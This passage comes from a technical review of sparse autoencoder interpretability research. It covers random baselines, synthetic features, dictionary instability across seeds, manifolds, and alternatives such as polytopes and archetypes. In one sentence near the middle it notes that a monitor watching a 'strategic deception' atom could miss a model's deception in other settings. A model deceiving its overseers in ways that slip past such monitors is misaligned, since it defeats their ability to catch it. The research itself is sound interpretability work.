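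| SAE | Variance explained | Probe, one atom | Probe, five atoms | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of atoms scored above 0.7.

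Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline did well on all of them. Across models, layers and designs, with three runs each, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for the single-atom probe and 20 of 30 for editing. When the probe used five atoms, the soft-frozen SAE had only about two thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

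The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A vector of length one that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in this layer typically overlap by about 0.02, so an atom could learn to overlap with a real feature almost 30 times as much as a random direction typically would. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves a component of about 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

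The frozen decoder is a cleaner control for the atoms' directions. It did much worse at reconstruction and editing, but almost as well with the single-atom probe. That probe may be too easy to pass, because it uses the best of 73,728 atoms and some will match a concept by chance.

Noise in the measures may also hide real differences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that single-atom probes on the five datasets Korznikov and colleagues used could not reliably rank similar SAEs. When he trained four variants from three random starts, a different variant scored best for each start. A version of the probe test with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure he tested. Testing the frozen SAEs with it would give a fairer comparison.

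### Data with known features

Explained variance separated trained SAEs from partly random ones in every comparison. To test whether this measure can be trusted, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activation vectors with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active ones.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which allows exactly 20 active atoms on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them the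 most common ones.

The space was so crowded that, if every active feature has a strength of 1, interference makes about 40 inactive features look at least that strong when read with simple inner products. Still, TopK's success with equally common features shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. The other SAEs learned wrong dictionaries that still reconstructed the data moderately well.

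Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a related failure on *SynthSAEBench*, their larger artificial dataset with correlated and hierarchical features. SAEs that chose their atoms by matching pursuit, a more flexible procedure, improved their reconstructions by exploiting interference, without learning the true features.

Chanin used the same dataset to check other measures against the true features, with 35 SAEs of different designs. Probe accuracy generally rose with the match between atoms and true directions. But probes that used 16 atoms to detect a single feature were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, even though the average cosine similarity between atoms and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test based on removing atoms linked to a spurious correlation did worse, ranking a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

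In these experiments the features existed, but the SAEs found something else. Good scores therefore do not guarantee that an SAE has found the right sparse features, even when the superposition hypothesis is true by construction.

### Clusters that organise nothing

Mendel's essay for Apollo Research describes a hypothetical space that people could mistake for superposition. Each point in the space is a sentence from the internet, and the distance between any two points matches their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. The points form clusters because many sentences are similar. An SAE might well find those clusters, but they result from arranging the sentences by meaning and do not determine the arrangement.

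A sparse dictionary could find features where there are none. Suppose, for example, that a network represents sentences about animals as points on a plane, with size along one axis and danger along the other, both measured from the average.

| Animal | Position (size, danger) |
|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) |
| Cow | (1, −1) |
| Wasp | (−1, 1) |
| Mouse | (−1, −1) |

An SAE with four atoms can give each animal its own, with perfect reconstruction and one active atom per sentence. Four interpretable atoms in two dimensions look like a clear case of superposition, but the later layers might use only size and danger. The four-atom description works less well for a goat, at (0, −1), which the SAE has to represent as half cow and half mouse.

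Mendel does not claim that language models work this way. He notes that the argument is most plausible while SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. Fewer rival explanations remain as an SAE's reconstruction, sparsity and labels improve.

### What activations alone cannot show

Two networks could have identical early layers but different later ones. An SAE trained on the last shared layer would find the same atoms for both, even if one network's later layers used "blue" and "square" separately and the other's used only "blue square". Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue on similar grounds in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that examining one layer's activations in isolation will probably reveal features of the activations rather than of the model.

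In one of their examples, a model computes a function of two inputs, $x$ and $y$. All the data happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the inputs as unrelated. A researcher who studied the activations would find the curve and might think it meaningful. Real text contains far more regularities than any model can learn to use, and many of them will leave traces in the model's activations.

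An SAE can also learn by-products of a computation as features. Suppose a layer computes the absolute value of $x$ with two neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the next layer reads only their sum. The activation vectors lie along the two axes, so an SAE will return one atom for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. Both are easy to label, but the next layer doesn't distinguish them, and the direction it reads, $(1, 1)$, is not in the dictionary.

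Here one can find the right direction by looking at the next layer's weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a harder case, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with each function spread over ten neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. An SAE might then return many atoms that almost make sense but interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Stefan Heimersheim proposes a test in which someone must tell five real SAE atoms from five made-up ones with similar properties, using the model's weights and perhaps a single prompt, but no dataset. Someone could pass an equivalent test on the 2022 toy model, because the feature directions stand out in its weights. For language models, Heimersheim suggests checking whether later layers suppress noise around an atom's direction, as some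 theories of computation in superposition predict.

He imagines a model trained on text that excludes Wikipedia. An SAE trained on the model's activations from text that includes Wikipedia articles might return an atom for Wikipedia's citation style, although nothing in the model's training would have led it to reserve a direction for that style. Similarly, an SAE trained on strategy games might return an atom for strategic deception when the model uses a broader variable for power dynamics. Anyone monitoring that atom would miss deception in other settings.

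The demand is reasonable for anyone who claims to have listed the model's own features, but the labels for those features cannot be read from the weights. A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's essay pointed out that someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

### Which replies meet the objection?

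Defenders can point out that abstract atoms appear mainly in trained models, which the entropy results support. This answers the charge that SAEs would have found the same things without training. Researchers should therefore rely on atoms that go beyond single tokens and are still easy to explain. But abstract atoms could also come from clusters in a space arranged by meaning, so they are better evidence that the model has learned abstractions than that it stores them in superposition.

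The reply that random networks preserve superposition already in the input is probably at least partly right, and the near-chance scores for pure noise support it. If so, SAEs are not inventing the structure they find. But an SAE can then succeed without revealing anything the network has learned, which is the main point of the objection.

Steering and ablation are the best reply, because they test what the model does with an atom. If changing an atom's activity reliably changes the output in the expected way, the atom is more than an unused pattern in the data. In the discussion of their essay, Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this as some evidence but ask how to distinguish a true feature from an atom that merely points in a similar direction. The soft-frozen SAEs show that this difficulty is real, because they matched trained ones at editing even though their atoms had to stay close to random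 vectors. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) adds that an intervention on a subspace can have the intended effect on a model's behaviour through an unintended mechanism. Causal tests can therefore support claims about particular directions without showing that a dictionary matches the model's own features.

One commenter replied that the match doesn't matter, because an SAE translates the model's language into ours and it makes little difference whether the translation is "red square" or "red" and "square". Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly. Atoms are still more useful than neurons if people can understand them, so the commenter's argument is a good defence of SAEs as a tool. But it doesn't support the inference to superposition, because a translation need not have the same structure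 as the original.

Chughtai and Bushnaq describe their argument as suggestive rather than decisive. Training adjusts early layers to suit later ones, so activations should contain some information about how the model uses them. Researchers can use more of this information by training a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, or a crosscoder, which describes several layers with one dictionary. But if a layer only rotates the complicated curve from the earlier example, both methods can still divide the curve into atoms that the model never uses.

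## Do different dictionaries agree on the features?

If a network has a definite set of features, two good dictionaries trained on its activations should both contain them. Agreement would not prove much by itself, because two SAEs can share the same bias. But if a dictionary's atoms change whenever a researcher changes an arbitrary setting, they can hardly be the one correct set of features.

### When do the data allow only one dictionary?

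A dictionary is identifiable if the data allow only one, apart from differences in the order and scale of its atoms. Reordering the atoms, or doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficients, doesn't change any reconstruction.

Identifiability always depends on assumptions. The theorem of Peng and colleagues, for example, requires exact sparse sums and enough variety in how features combine. Even with a known dictionary, the coefficients may not be unique. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two atoms of length one. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that a decomposition with $k$ active atoms is the only one that sparse if

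$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

For 100,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.031, so the guarantee covers at most 16 active atoms. If the directions are random, the largest overlap is about 0.2, and the guarantee covers only two or three. This is a worst-case bound, and sparse decompositions are often unique well beyond it. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) cite a result by Wu and Yu that allows on the order of $1/\mu^2$ active atoms. That result is only local, so it does not rule out a very different dictionary.

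Identifiability can fail when, for example, a concept's activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle. Four atoms pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. Turning all four by 30 degrees gives another dictionary with the same error and the same average sparsity penalty, so which one the SAE learns depends on its random starting weights.

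### Changing the random seed

Early results suggested that different dictionaries mostly agree. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training gave similar results with two seeds, and other early work on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of atoms recurred. But those SAEs were fairly small and used a ReLU with a sparsity penalty.

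Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained larger SAEs with the newer TopK design. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. An algorithm then paired the atoms of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They counted an atom as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

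Two SAEs with about 33,000 atoms each, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their atoms. Two SAEs with 131,000 atoms each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared atoms were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

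Overlap between dictionaries increased with longer training but decreased as the dictionaries grew. The decrease counts against the prediction that large dictionaries will converge on one set of features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss having many local optima where training can stop.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms each and looked for every atom's direction in the other 95. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of them. About half of the atoms were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and about a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). With ten times as much training data, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

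The unstable atoms were also active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them harmed the SAE's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable atoms did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable atoms collapsed, although automated labels still scored well. Stability therefore distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which interpretability scores often fail to do.

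### Changing the number of active atoms

Researchers usually treat L0, the average number of active atoms per input, as a free choice that trades sparsity against accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong atoms.

They used five perpendicular features, with an average of two active per input. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The atoms for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction.

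This happens because an SAE with too few active atoms must sometimes leave out a feature that is present. If that feature often occurs with another, mixing some of it into the other's atom reduces the average error. When two features tend to exclude each other, the SAE instead subtracts some of one from the other's atom. An atom for French poetry might then contain a small negative amount of the "Harry Potter" feature, even though a negative amount of that feature has no meaning.

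In a larger test, each input had about 11 of 50 features active. An SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity, as is standard, would therefore choose the wrong dictionary. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its atoms remained correct.

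Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. In the toy models, the average overlap between atoms was lowest at the right L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used overlap to estimate it for language models. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes using a few atoms also worked best at roughly that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough, because in one layer of Gemma the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of higher values.

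These results also make agreement between seeds harder to interpret. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active atoms in their GPT-2 SAEs from 32 to 80, the share of stable atoms fell from 62% to 50%. If a low L0 mixes features, the more reproducible SAEs may be the less accurate ones, because minimizing the loss can produce the same mistake in every run.

### Changing the encoder

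The design of the SAE affects stability too. The table shows the results for the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 atoms in every SAE. (JumpReLU gives each atom its own learned threshold.)

| Design | Active atoms | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

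Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, explain why different designs might also find different concepts. In common designs, the encoder's nonlinearity amounts to replacing the output $v$ of its linear map with the nearest point in some set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \lVert \pi - v\rVert^2.$$

For a ReLU, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, the lists may also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. If $v = (3, -1, 2)$, the ReLU gives $(3, 0, 2)$, while TopK with $k = 1$ gives $(3, 0, 0)$. (JumpReLU combines two such steps.)

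This choice determines the shape of the region in which an atom can be active. An atom can respond to one concept alone only if the concept fits inside a region of that shape, so each design relies on an assumption about how concepts are arranged.

| Encoder | Where an atom is active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
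| TopK | In a set of cone-like regions | Concepts differ in angle and need equally many dimensions |
| SpaDE, a design by Hindupur and colleagues | Near a learned point | Concepts lie at a distance from one another |

Suppose three concepts form the corners of a triangle and a fourth lies in the middle. Any half-plane that contains the middle also contains at least one corner. A ReLU atom that responds to the fourth concept must therefore also respond to at least one of the others, however well the SAE is trained.

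Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in a plane, some of which no straight line could separate from the others. They scored each atom by its F1, which is 1 if the atom responds to every point in a cluster and nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 for a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 for an inseparable one. An atom scores exactly 0.5 if it responds to the whole cluster and to two others of equal size. The best SpaDE atoms scored 1 for both kinds of cluster.

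TopK did only moderately well on both clusters. Another experiment, on clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, showed the effect of its assumption about dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension.

However, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, every input in these experiments belonged to only one concept. Under superposition, a feature shifts the activation vector instead of placing it in a cluster. The experiments show that the choice of encoder can hide a concept, but they are less informative about features that add together. SpaDE also had the cleanest atoms for image classes in a vision model, but each image again belonged to only one class.

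### Several dictionaries for one curve

If concepts are curves or surfaces, disagreement between seeds is much less surprising. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different runs may divide the same manifold in different ways, as with the four atoms on the circle.

In their definition, an SAE *captures* a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ if one small group $G$ of atoms can rebuild every point on it:

$$\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_{j \in G} c_j(x)\,u_j \Bigr\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{M}.$$

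The group should be no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. (In practice it may need a few more atoms, because coefficients cannot be negative. A circle around the origin needs at least three.)

They also prove that capture is possible. Suppose $k$ atoms span exactly the subspace that contains the manifold, and every pair of atoms in the dictionary overlaps by less than $1/(2k-1)$. If the reconstruction error is also low, an ideal sparse decoder will use those $k$ atoms for every point. The overlap condition is a rearrangement of Donoho and Elad's. It requires overlaps of less than a third for a circle and less than about 0.09 for a curve in six dimensions. The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such a dictionary, or that an SAE's one-step encoder will match the ideal decoder.

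An SAE can also divide the manifold between atoms. For the weekday circle, the possibilities look like this:

| Regime | Atoms for the weekdays | Are they active together? |
|---|---|---|
| Shattering | One for each day | Almost never |
| Compact capture | The same few for every day, used as coordinates | Nearly always |
| Dilution | Many, each covering a few neighbouring days | Some pairs are and others are not |

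Bhalla and colleagues produced all three regimes with artificial data. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions and made each input by summing points from several of them. SAEs with 512 atoms captured the manifolds best when about four atoms were active. When fewer were active, unrelated groups of atoms covered different parts of a manifold. When more were active, many of the atoms active at each point were redundant.

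They found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. Across five SAE designs with 64 to 256 active atoms, rebuilding a manifold as well as possible took many more atoms than the manifold had dimensions. When the manifold represented calendar years, most of the SAEs had some atoms for the decade and others for the last digit, which became active every ten years. The last-digit atoms look more like one part of a factored code than sections of a curve, so dividing up a curve may not be the whole explanation.

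An individual atom then gives only a partial view, but a group of them may reveal the curve. Atoms that cover different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by when they were active. They used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Bigr),$$

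where $s_i$ is 1 if atom $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The number $h_i$ accounts for how often the atom is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two atoms. It is positive for atoms that tend to be active together and negative for atoms that exclude each other. Both can be signs of a shared manifold, so the method looks for groups with strong links of either sign.

On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds. In Llama, the method recovered known structures for temperature and colour and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But any group of related atoms will trace out some shape, so the new structure would need a causal test. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because atoms that respond to several things blur the groups.

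### Do manifolds use up the atoms?

Dividing a curve more finely might also stop a larger SAE from finding new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of distributing $N$ atoms among features. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has loss $L_i(n_i)$ when it gets $n_i$ atoms, the best distribution minimises

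$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If each feature is a single direction, it needs only one atom, and additional atoms go to rarer and rarer features. But if a feature lies on a circle, an SAE could keep reducing its loss slightly by adding dozens of atoms for that feature. When the concept is common, this small reduction can be larger than the one from finding a rare feature.

Suppose feature frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and each feature's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, using ten times as many atoms would yield only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million atoms found just 3 million features.

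This may not happen in practice. When Michaud and colleagues varied the points' distance from the origin, as would happen if a concept could be weak or strong, the gains stopped at about two atoms per dimension. They also found few atoms with nearly identical neighbours in published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, although finely divided curves should produce many. They leave the question open for real SAEs. The dilution in Llama suggests that SAEs often use more atoms than the toy result would predict, but it doesn't suggest that the number keeps growing.

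Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a more pessimistic result for features of fixed strength. If a feature varies in $r$ dimensions but only $k < r$ atoms may represent it at once, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires at least on the order of

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(r-k)/k}$$

atoms, where $t$ is the feature's length. For a circle and one active atom, halving the error doubles the requirement. For a six-dimensional feature, it multiplies it by 32. They also prove that a sparsity penalty favours extra atoms even when a basis would rebuild the feature exactly, for much the same reason that it favours a "blue square" atom over separate ones for blue and square.

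Their alternative, called SASA, groups atoms into small subspaces and limits the number of active groups instead of the number of active atoms. A weekday group can then use all its atoms at once and still count as one active group. In GPT-2, they compared SASA, with 4,096 groups of six atoms, to ordinary SAEs with the same total number of atoms.

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
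| Full absorption on the first-letter task | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying which weekday, month, country or similar was present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Share of the model's performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

In Mistral 7B, one group contained the complete circle of months. Removing the group's subspace from the activations reduced the probability of a month name, where one was expected, from 86% to 41%. However, SASA also assumes a group size, which the researcher chooses. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, which may be a single concept of calendar time or several concepts that happened to fit into the group's six dimensions.

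### No true features, or several valid descriptions?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Disagreement between SAEs doesn't establish the stronger claim that no such list exists, because SAEs also miss features that experimenters have put into the data themselves.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that SAEs can disagree between runs even about features that are present in the data. They used 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and SAEs found them in nearly every run. The other 20 shared a plane, which the SAEs divided differently in each run, so their directions reappeared only about 25% of the time.

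Similarly, the subspace spanned by the unstable atoms from one GPT-2 run also described those from other runs well. But its effective dimension was about 450 to 500 out of 768. Two fairly arbitrary subspaces of that size would overlap a lot, so this is much weaker evidence than a shared plane would be. The unstable atoms' labels also mostly refer to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters, which are not obvious examples of curved concepts. Manifolds probably explain some of the disagreement, but there is little reason yet to think they explain most of it.

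A better test would compare small groups of atoms across seeds. One SAE might use nine atoms for the weekdays and another twelve. If both describe the same features in different ways, the two groups should span nearly the same few dimensions, while random groups of the same size should not. Moving the activations from Monday to Tuesday within either group's subspace should change the model's answers in the same way. As dictionaries grow, these subspaces should stay the same even if the individual atoms agree less. If the groups varied as much as the atoms do, it would be much harder to maintain that the SAEs describe the same features.

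## What could replace directions as the unit of explanation?

SAEs might give different results because no single list of directions is the right description. Feature manifolds and factored codes still rely on directions or small subspaces that mean the same thing everywhere in activation space. Some researchers drop that assumption and explain networks through regions of the space or weighted averages of typical examples. Others decompose the weights instead of the activations.

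### Regions with the same active neurons

A ReLU network is nonlinear overall but linear across inputs that activate the same neurons. Each neuron in a layer has a flat boundary and is active on one side of it and inactive on the other. These boundaries divide the layer's input space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the layer applies a single matrix and adds a constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that, even with several layers, all inputs with the same pattern of active neurons form one convex polytope, so a straight line between any two of them stays inside it.

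*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed these regions as the unit of explanation. It names each polytope by a binary code with one digit per neuron. In the example of three features at 120 degrees, the three ReLU readouts divide the plane into six wedges. The wedge around $v_1$ has the code 100 because only the first readout is positive there, and the wedge between $v_1$ and $v_2$ has the code 110. In this example, the polytopes describe how a network handles superposition, since their boundaries mark where the ReLU begins to remove interference.

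The two views differ once the neurons have thresholds. Suppose each neuron subtracts 0.5 from its readout before applying the ReLU.

| Activation vector | Readouts | After the threshold and ReLU | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1 + 0.8v_2$ | 0.6, 0.3, −0.9 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 100 |
| The same vector, three times as long | 1.8, 0.9, −2.7 | 1.3, 0.4, 0 | 110 |

Both rows have the same direction, but the next layer receives one feature in the first and two in the second. In a list of directions, the longer vector appears as the same content at greater strength.

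A layer with $N$ neurons can have up to $2^N$ codes, far too many to interpret one by one. But neighbouring polytopes differ by only one neuron and usually transform their inputs in similar ways, so Black and colleagues treat a group of nearby polytopes as a feature. They tested this idea on GPT-2 and the image classifier InceptionV1, with mixed results:

- Clustering GPT-2's codes grouped text by meaning, even though the codes omit how active each neuron is. One cluster contained different terms for patients in medical trials. However, directions from a standard factorisation method also seemed mostly monosemantic, and they kept their meaning across many polytopes.
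- Boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.
- Black and colleagues expected the predicted class to change where a lengthened or shortened activation vector crossed many boundaries. The boundaries were densest about halfway to the origin, but the class often changed when they lengthened the vector, where boundaries were sparse.

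The main objection to polytopes is that they describe the network accurately but are hard to use. Clustering puts every activation vector in exactly one group, like an SAE with one active atom, so it cannot describe a vector as a combination of independent parts. Language models also use smooth activation functions, which blur the boundaries between polytopes, and attention multiplies activations from different tokens. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the gains outweighed the drawbacks. They did not reject superposition, and suggested combining polytopes with a large dictionary of directions, because each combination of active features produces its own pattern of interference.

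### Regions learned from the activations

One can also learn regions from where the activation vectors cluster, without using the neurons' boundaries. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did this with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that describes data as many overlapping Gaussian clouds. A vector in region $k$ is approximately

$$x \approx \mu_k + B_k z,$$

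where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $B_k$ are ten directions that apply only in that region, and $z$ says how far the vector lies from the centre along each of them. Training adjusts the centres and directions to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. The model then calculates how likely each vector is to belong to each region.

One region of activation space in Llama 3.1 8B contains uses of the word "National". Moving an activation vector towards the region's centre promotes continuations such as "Association", "Museum" and "Championship". Within the region, one direction promotes "League" and "Football", while another promotes "Commission" and "Congress".

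Shafran and colleagues tested whether such parts isolate variables that the model uses. They selected the relevant parts with labelled examples and measured how accurately interventions on them changed the model's answers. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Variable | SAE | Learned regions | DAS, a supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
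| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Position of a multiple-choice answer | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |

The centres alone did about as well on the first three variables, but accuracy on multiple-choice answers fell from 80% to 39%. Some variables therefore appear only in the local offsets.

The steering results are harder to interpret. Moving activations towards a centre roughly doubled the median score of SAE steering in Gemma and improved it by about a third in Llama, except in one layer. But this intervention gradually replaces the whole activation vector, including anything unrelated to the concept. The test prompt, "I think that", contained little else to lose. (Simply telling the model which concept to discuss worked better than either method.)

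Regions also have trouble with independent attributes, for the same reason as conjunction features. A region model needs either a centre for every combination of attributes or local directions that cover most of the variation. Using regions doesn't prevent splitting either. When Shafran and colleagues increased the number of regions, the regions became narrower, and 61% of those they checked shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. For example, "emotions" occupied several regions.

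The method is linear within each region but lets the directions differ between regions. Its success shows that activations cluster in useful ways, but features could still overlap inside the clusters.

### Weighted averages of archetypes

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. They propose that its activation vectors are sums of weighted averages of typical points, called archetypes. For example, the model would place an image patch between a few typical animals, do the same for colours and textures, and add the results.

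In their Minkowski representation hypothesis, archetypes come in groups, and an activation vector has the form

$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1.$$

Here $S$ is the small set of groups in use, $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ in group $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is its weight. The weighted averages of a group's archetypes fill a convex shape, such as a triangle for three archetypes. The Minkowski sum of several shapes is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each shape.

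Suppose the animal group has three archetypes in a plane, with rabbit at $(1,1)$, cat at $(5,1)$ and horse at $(3,5)$. We can start from a mixed animal and move in a straight line towards the rabbit and past it.

| Weights on rabbit, cat and horse | Position | In the triangle? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | (2.5, 2) | Yes |
| 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | (1.75, 1.5) | Yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 1) | Yes, at the rabbit corner |
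| 1.5, −0.25, −0.25 | (−0.5, 0) | No |

In this picture, nothing can be more rabbit-like than the rabbit corner, and steering past it produces a vector with no meaning. Inner products are also misleading, since the rabbit's vector has an inner product of only 2 with itself, but 6 with the cat's and 8 with the horse's.

A linear probe would still work, because the rabbit's weight at any point $(x_1, x_2)$ in the triangle is exactly $1.375 - 0.25x_1 - 0.125x_2$. Linear decodability therefore doesn't distinguish this hypothesis from ordinary feature directions. This hypothesis differs in that the weights are limited and trade off against each other, so becoming more like a rabbit means becoming less like a cat or a horse.

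Fel and colleagues derive this geometry from attention. An attention head returns a weighted average of value vectors, one from each token, with positive weights that add up to 1. The layer adds the outputs of its heads, giving a sum of weighted averages. This is correct, but the value vectors change with every image, whereas the hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes. The derivation also applies to any attention layer, including one whose value vectors are sums of overlapping feature directions. It shows that the geometry is possible, but it isn't evidence against superposition.

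The experiments are suggestive at best. Ten archetypes per image reconstructed that image's activations with less error than an SAE with 32,000 atoms, eight of which were active at a time. But each set of archetypes was specific to one image, which has only 261 tokens, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images.

Fel and colleagues also found that straight lines between activation vectors quickly left the data, while paths through neighbouring vectors stayed close to it. They count this as support, but a sum of convex shapes is convex and should contain the straight lines. To explain why the lines leave the data, they would have to assume that the two vectors use different groups or that the data fill their shape unevenly. Paths made of recorded vectors will also stay near the data under almost any hypothesis. They call the evidence preliminary and acknowledge that other geometries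 could produce the same patterns.

Even if the hypothesis is true, activations from one layer may not reveal the groups. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions and also the sum of three line segments. Even with every point in the hexagon, we could not tell whether there were two groups of three archetypes or three groups of two. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to determine which grouping is correct.

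The proposal keeps much of superposition: contributions still add up, few groups are in use at once, and there are more archetypes than dimensions. If each group contains only the origin and one vector $v_i$, the formula reduces to the original sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$, with every strength limited to between 0 and 1. (The sum of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues use is also a Minkowski sum, but its shapes may be curved.)

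### Parts of the weights

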